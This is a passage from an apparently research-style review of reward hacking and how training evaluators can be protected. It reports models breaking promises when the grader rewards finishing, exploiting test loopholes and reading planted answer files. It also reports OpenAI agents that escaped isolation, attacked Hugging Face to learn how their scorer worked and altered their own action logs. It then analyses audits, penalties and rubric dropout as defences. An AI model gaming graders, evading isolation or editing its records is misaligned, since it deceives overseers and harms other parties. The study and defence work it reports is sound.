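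The researchers had to vary both parties' preferences together. In early tests, they taught models about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would agree, and adopted the style. A model could likewise follow a grader's preference because it inferred that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't simply becoming more responsive to the documents.

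The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish the task. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, they said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
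|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on believing that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

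Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b this way, and its average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the difference was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents didn't mention the tricks these models had learned, so the models had apparently picked up something more general.

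The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks, and the increase was unclear on two of the four main coding tests. The method isn't always accurate, either. When the researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests.

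The models never had access to a grader's hidden material, but a general belief about what graders reward was enough to change their behavior. Developers can keep an answer key secret, but it is much harder to hide that coding models usually earn reward by passing tests.

### Knowledge that comes before the cheating

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied how a policy learns about its evaluator during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, with GRPO on programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, while a complete set measured true success. The model's prompt contained only the problem.

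At each stage, the researchers showed the model the same finished programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the evaluator would accept it, and what might let a wrong program pass. Two other language models scored the replies. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the evaluator's verdict at about step 47, and for explaining loopholes at about step 103. It began sustained cheating, in at least a quarter of its answers, at about step 164.

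True success peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share of tests passed under the flawed evaluator rose to 86%. The early training looked like useful learning, and some of it was. A model that can judge whether a program is correct can use that skill to improve its own work, and also to recognise when a wrong program has passed the evaluator.

The model's assessments of cheating programs changed accordingly. At step 40, it defended 82% of them as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended only 14% and described 74% as wrong.

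Knowledge of the evaluator predicted later cheating better than the current cheating rate did. Some versions cheated in less than 5% of answers but showed strong knowledge of the evaluator, and 20 steps later they cheated in 37%. Versions that already cheated in 15–30% of answers but showed little of this knowledge reached only 25%.

When the researchers blocked two of the loopholes partway through training, the policy switched to the third. It got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began using it heavily. The policies that Cundy and Gleave trained against a lie detector similarly shifted towards lies the detector missed.

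Beigi and colleagues also replaced the flawed reward with the true one after cheating reached 40%. Cheating dropped to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's knowledge of the loopholes hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, cheating took 22 steps to reach 25%, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who fixes an evaluator may therefore stop the cheating without removing what the policy learned from the old one.

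The questions asked about loopholes directly, so good answers don't prove that the model thinks about loopholes when it writes a program. But the researchers also found patterns in its activations that matched knowledge of the loopholes, and removing them lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy measured without the evaluator only fell from 61% to 59%. Some answers that had been cheats became ordinary failures. The researchers had planted the loopholes themselves, and real evaluators may have flaws that are harder to find.

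Written reasoning reveals only part of what a policy knows. When Beigi and colleagues questioned a model about loopholes, about a third of the knowledge they drew out was missing from its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 for reward-seeking and found that the models discussed the grader in 30–32% of attempts but chose a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

The same kind of behaviour appears in ordinary training tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed coding attempts and classified 8.8% of them as "evaluator-aware patching". These attempts passed 56.4% of the time, slightly less than the average of 60.0%. Paying attention to the evaluator may not have helped, or agents may have done it more often on difficult tasks.

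### Files within reach

An agent with access to a computer may not need to infer the hidden information, because someone may have left the answers there. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) deliberately added a folder of answers to 89 tasks in which an agent works through a computer's command line. The folder contained the reference solution, the tests used for scoring, and a note explaining what the files were. Software recorded every access, so the researchers didn't need a judge to decide whether an agent had used the folder.

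They tested five agents with no warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
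| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column is hard to interpret as misconduct, because the task included no instruction to stay out of the folder. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, since a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but usually doesn't know in advance what has leaked.

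Telling agents exactly what to avoid worked much better than this general request. Gemini accessed the files more often after either of the two vaguer warnings than with no warning, but its rate also fell sharply once the instructions named the files or the folder. In one run, however, GLM-5.2 reasoned that even a direct instruction not to read the files might not forbid running them.

Agents opened the tests more often than the solution. They also accessed the folder more often on harder tasks, as expected if agents look more when the information is more useful. Harder tasks also take longer, which gives agents more time to come across the folder, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because half of the first accesses happened in the first quarter of a run.

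An earlier experiment avoids this complication by varying the difficulty of the same games. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), language models played text games such as Wordle with a mock file system that contained the answer. Cheating generally increased as the games got harder. On average, the twelve models read the answer in 12.7% of attempts, ranging from 0% for three models to 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

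Both experiments tested finished models, so they measure how readily agents take hidden material, not how training changes this. But if an agent opened the tests during training and scored better as a result, training would make it more likely to open them again.

Removing the answers from a task beforehand can keep agents from benefiting when they search for them. In the Qwen Team's training tasks, agents still searched the project's history in 21.1% of attempts, even though the team had already removed the later changes that contained the fix. The attempts that included a search passed 56.6% of the time, which was below the average.

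### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents went much further to learn about their evaluator, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

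OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden string as proof of success. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, about 1,200 found a way to communicate with each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

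Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer, a hidden string, for any task. But the paper that describes ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string, and would fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

They therefore put most of their effort into understanding the scorer and finding ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs. METR concludes that this seems to have been a stronger motive than stealing answer keys.

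METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting the strings they had generated. Their false belief in the check stopped them from using this simple cheat, but it also gave them a reason to attack another company's systems.

By cooperating, the agents learned things that a single agent couldn't. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others. A participant with many accounts in a competition has a similar advantage, because they can sacrifice one account's score to help another.

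At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful alterations. Every alteration the investigators found was a small test, but they relied heavily on AI agents to search the records, so they may have missed others.

These were evaluation runs, not training runs, and the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour had developed. OpenAI has said that since May, agents had also used unsanctioned message boards during training. The agents' persistence is consistent with Højmark and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can make models give more weight to what a grader rewards, but it doesn't show that training caused the attack.

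The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, even though a scorer that could read it would have learned exactly what they were doing. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. If so, the reasoning remained informative because it had never affected the agents' reward.

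## Ways to keep the evaluator's advantage, and what they cost

OpenAI's agents did not use an easy way to cheat because they thought the scorer might check how they had found their answers. A developer can create the same risk on purpose by auditing a random sample of outputs and penalising any cheating found.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a hack earns g more than honest work if nobody catches it, and F less if an audit does. If audits catch it with probability p, its average advantage over honest work is

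(1 − p) × g − p × F.

This is negative when F > g(1 − p)/p. With g = 1 and p = 0.01, the penalty F must exceed 0.99/0.01 = 99.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders applies this rule, which Jeremy Bentham proposed for criminal punishment in 1789, to copied essays. An overseer that can't search a whole library compares each essay with a random selection of books. If it reads 100 of 10,000 books, it has a 1% chance of finding the one the policy copied, and with a large enough penalty, copying lowers the policy's expected reward. The overseer therefore doesn't have to meet the refinement argument's requirement that it know everything the policy knows.

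The rule works less well when the policy isn't sure whether it is breaking the rule. Saunders gives the example of a policy whose writing might resemble an existing book by accident. The policy would rather write about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare, because so many books about Shakespeare exist, even if the user would prefer an essay on Shakespeare. A fixed penalty also favours faults that audits rarely find. Scaling the penalty to each fault's chance of detection would help, but the overseer would have to estimate that chance.

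Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. Two of the detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested gave honest, passing code average cheating scores of 0.34 and 0.14. With a penalty weight of 10, those scores subtract an average of 3.4 and 1.4 points from work that earns 1. Ignoring scores below 0.5 reduced the harm. With a third detector, doing so raised the share of honest passes late in training from 6.2% to 17.1%, although some cheating remained.

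### Rare heavy penalties and frequent mild ones

The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime implies that only the expected fine p × F (the probability of an audit times the size of the fine) should matter, so a developer could save money by auditing rarely and punishing heavily. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. An ordinary reward model scored every answer. If an answer was audited, a score from two larger reward models replaced the ordinary one, minus a fine that grew with how much the ordinary model had overrated the answer.

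The table shows how often two judges preferred the trained policy's answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Answers audited | Size of fine (F) | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 0 | 68.0% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| Most suspicious (5% planned) | 20 | 73.1% |

The three random schemes with fines all have p × F = 1, so the average fine is 1 in each, but the rare heavy fines achieved almost nothing. The fine's standard deviation is √(F − 1), which is 7 when F is 50 and 2 when F is 5. In the runs with the rarest audits, a few heavily fined answers dominated the updates. More frequent audits use more resources and also put more of the better reward models' scores into training. The row with no fine suggests that this extra information explains only part of the benefit.

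Targeted audits checked answers that the ordinary reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. They gave the best result, but the share of answers audited rose to 8.2% as the policy's answers changed during training. Per audit, targeting was no more effective than random choice. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold. The policy may have been learning to stay below it, which would not be possible with random audits because they have no threshold, but the excess could also be chance.

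Two defences that take fewer resources than audits made the policy worse than it was without audits. A length penalty lowered the preference rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 61.4%.

### Where GRPO limits the penalty

GRPO normally divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, but Wang and colleagues didn't. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division limits the effect of a huge penalty. If one answer in a group of K gets an enormous penalty, its normalised score approaches −(K − 1)/√K, and every other answer's score approaches +1/√K. In a group of 16, these limits are −3.75 and +0.25. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million therefore makes almost no difference, and any hack in the group that escaped the audit still gets a positive score.

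Li and colleagues instead chose a moderate penalty and audited the groups where it would have the most effect. They used Wong and colleagues' LeetCode task, in which a policy can replace the function that runs the tests. An uncaught hack earned 3.5 points, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught hack −2.5. A caught hack was therefore 3 points below an ordinary failure, the same distance that an uncaught hack was above it. If all the passing answers in a group are hacks and an audit catches them all, the penalty exactly reverses the update.

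They started with the groups that had the fewest passing answers, because GRPO rewards a hack most when few other answers pass. In a group of 16 where the answers that don't pass are ordinary failures, a hack gets a normalised score of +3.75 if it is the only pass and +0.56 if it is one of 12 passes.

| Which passing answers they audited (up to a third) | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
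| Random answers | 46–56% |
| Random groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to 0% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes used about half as many audits as either random method, because the number of passing answers to check fell as hacking disappeared. But stopping the hacking required a minimum amount of auditing. When only a tenth of passing answers could be audited, 40–45% of answers were still hacks at the end. Quadrupling the penalty suppressed hacking only temporarily.

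Random audits can work if the correction isn't limited in this way. Moya and colleagues corrected the gradient directly and needed to audit only a quarter of accepted responses. Li and colleagues also tried auditing random groups and scaling up the corrections to account for the groups they skipped. This suppressed most hacking, but on an arithmetic task it left the policy 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points less accurate than auditing the groups with the fewest passes. The scaled corrections were noisier, which seems to have hurt learning.

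All of these audits were close to perfect by design. If real audits had blind spots, the policy could learn to exploit those too.

A heavier penalty for hacking may not reduce hacking if the auditor also responds to incentives. Suppose the auditor loses 1 point for each audit and gains 20 for each hack it catches. It will audit only when at least 5% of answers are hacks, so the hacking rate settles at 5% however heavy the penalty is. A heavier penalty just lets the auditor check less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this result, known as the "paradox of penalties", to a model that solves problems and another that audits it. In such a system, a developer would reduce hacking by reducing the points the auditor loses per audit or increasing the points it gains per catch.

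### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

Randomness can also change what the evaluator looks for. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. All 16 answers in a group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, the researchers also tested the policy on new questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much and never affected training. With the full rubric, the policy's score on medical questions from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

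The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's.

| | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, stronger judge | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, gap | 40.3 points | 38.7 points | 38.4 points |
| Science, stronger judge | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, gap | 37.2 points | 29.9 points | 29.5 points |

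Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran almost every experiment only once, but they trained a 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. The gains in science are more convincing.

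Dropout barely changes which answers score highest on average. If each criterion has the same chance of being dropped, every answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the same proportion. But the lead becomes noisier if it depends on one criterion than if it is spread across several. If an answer leads by 4 points and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the lead has a variance of 4 when it comes from a single criterion and 1 when it comes from four criteria worth a point each. A trick that satisfies one criterion may therefore be harder to learn than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

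Many rubrics state the same requirement twice. With independent 50% dropout, both copies are dropped only a quarter of the time, so the policy is usually still rewarded for the same behaviour. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

### Secret coins

Complexity theory provides a case where unpredictable questions give a mathematical guarantee. A *graph* is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a powerful but untrusted prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. Sudan and Oshman (2009), in *Lecture 15*, describe how a much weaker verifier can test the claim:

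1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. It shuffles that graph's labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are, a shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. Each coin toss is independent, so earlier rounds don't help the prover, and the chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An answer key doesn't have this protection if the same questions are reused.

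This protocol would fail if the prover could see the coin, but another protocol can test the same claim without secrets. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that public random choices can replace secret ones in any interactive proof, with only a few extra rounds. Arnon and Rothblum (2021) explain the idea with the same problem in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*. If the graphs have n points and no symmetries, shuffling their points produces 2 × n! different graphs when they are not isomorphic, but only n! when they are. The prover therefore has to show that the larger number is right.

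With six points, the numbers are 1,440 and 720. The verifier publicly chooses a random function that assigns each graph one of 4,096 values, and then a random target value. The prover has to find a shuffled graph with that value and show how it was made. The prover can do this at least 28% of the time if the claim is true and at most 18% of the time if it is false, so enough repetitions will distinguish the two cases.

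The prover can know everything about this test except the random choices the verifier hasn't made yet. Similarly, a developer could publish how it selects tests, as long as it selects them after the policy has submitted its answer.

However, Goldwasser and Sipser's method for giving up secrecy can require vastly more computation from an honest prover. Arnon and Rothblum show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no general method that treats the original protocol as a black box can avoid this. The guarantee also requires a claim with a precise mathematical meaning, which "this essay is helpful" lacks.

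### Fresh questions and private benchmarks

Evaluators can keep tests written in advance private or replace them regularly. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) analyses private benchmarks as a game between an evaluator and a company that trains models. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the company has no incentive to do well on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a private list, the company should train for every task it thinks might appear, possibly including some the evaluator hasn't thought of.

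Each round of testing reveals some of the list. In their model, the loss from the company specialising in the evaluator's tasks has an upper limit proportional to

m / (m + N),

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of possible tasks. Suppose N is 400. After 100 rounds, the limit is 20% of its maximum if each round uses one task and 80% if each round uses 16. But a score based on one task is much noisier, with about four times the standard deviation.

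To solve this problem, the evaluator has to both replace old questions and add kinds of task it had neglected, for example by following up users' reports of failures. If it only replaces old questions with new ones of the same kind, the company can still learn what kinds of task it prefers. In a simulation with 400 tasks based on a real benchmark, the loss kept growing when the evaluator didn't add neglected kinds of task, and rose and then fell when it did. But finding and adding tasks is slow. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

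Coarser scores slow the leak without requiring new material. However, if a developer replaces the number of tests passed out of 20 with a single pass or fail, a program that passes 12 tests and one that passes 15 both fail, so GRPO can't favour the better one.

A developer can also keep some checks out of training, as SpecBench did with its hidden tests. Yang and colleagues kept their stronger judge out of training, and a developer could have used its scores to decide when to stop. Training with the full rubric and stopping when the judge's score peaked would have given 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, better than the later averages with dropout. These peaks are slightly inflated because the same scores are used to find them. But choosing one of 30 checkpoints reveals at most about five bits about the judge, far less than using it to score every answer during training.

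### When opacity deters gaming

Economists have studied whether employers should hide how they reward work. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who wants balanced effort on two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer pays both tasks at the same published rate, the worker does only the easier one.

The employer can instead toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays more. Doing only one task is then a gamble, so a worker who dislikes risk will work on both. The employer has to pay the worker extra for the risk that remains.

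Ederer and colleagues prove that transparency is better if the worker doesn't privately know which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to work on both, or if balance between the tasks is worth little to the employer. Opacity can be better if the worker only slightly prefers one task, if the worker is very risk-averse and performance is easy to measure accurately, or if measurement errors are small or affect both tasks alike.

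The condition about risk matters for training because reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward, like a worker who is indifferent to risk. Tossing a coin between two criteria gives such a policy the same incentive as giving each half the weight in every score. Hiding the choice therefore adds no deterrence, although the extra noise may affect learning, as in Rubric Dropout.

Random selection is still useful because it lets a developer use a large set of tests without running all of them on every program. If a developer has 1,000 tests and runs a random 50 on each program, the score is on average the same as if it ran them all. A program that only stores the answers to a few known tests would then receive very little reward.

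### When opacity hurts the evaluator

Secrecy can also lead an evaluator to reject good work. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that scores loan applicants who can change some of their details to look more creditworthy. Suppose applicants with a true score of at least 600 are good risks, and anyone can raise their score by up to 50 points at an acceptable cost, so the bank requires 650. If everyone knows the rule, all the good applicants can reach 650 and none of the others can.

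Now suppose the bank keeps the rule secret, and applicants conclude from their friends' results that the threshold is 640. Those with true scores between 600 and 640 raise their scores to 640 and stop, while those between 640 and 650 see no need to change anything. The bank rejects them all, so it loses every good applicant with a true score between 600 and 650 because applicants were wrong about the threshold by 10 points.

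Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the bank's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public. Secrecy can correct only the decisions that the public rule gets wrong. If the public rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, secrecy can fix at most those 5%. So if secrecy changes the decision for more than 10% of applicants, it must create more errors than it removes.

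In an experiment with about 20,000 real loan records and simulated applicants, keeping the bank's rule secret raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points (the "price of opacity") when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, the bank rejected roughly half the qualified applicants it would have approved under a public rule. The bank had designed its rule for applicants who knew it. A rule designed for uninformed applicants might do better, but the bank would have to know what those applicants believed about the rule.

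### Hidden checks should follow from the instructions

A policy can't deliberately meet a requirement it can't infer. One medical prompt in Yang and colleagues' training data asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury. The rubric gives credit for the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and for a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A good doctor could answer the question perfectly without either. If a policy learns to earn these points, it has learned the rubric writer's habits, which is the kind of knowledge that hiding the rubric is supposed to keep from it.

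SpecBench's hidden tests avoid this by combining features that the specification already requires to work together. CUA-Gym's barrier between the solution and the scoring program has a similar purpose. Developers can test for the problem by giving the instructions to a capable person or model that hasn't seen the hidden criteria. If careful, correct work still fails, the criteria probably include a requirement that isn't in the instructions.

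Criteria that follow from the instructions are also safer if they leak, because the general requirements behind the tests are already part of the policy's task. A policy could still memorise the answer to a particular test.
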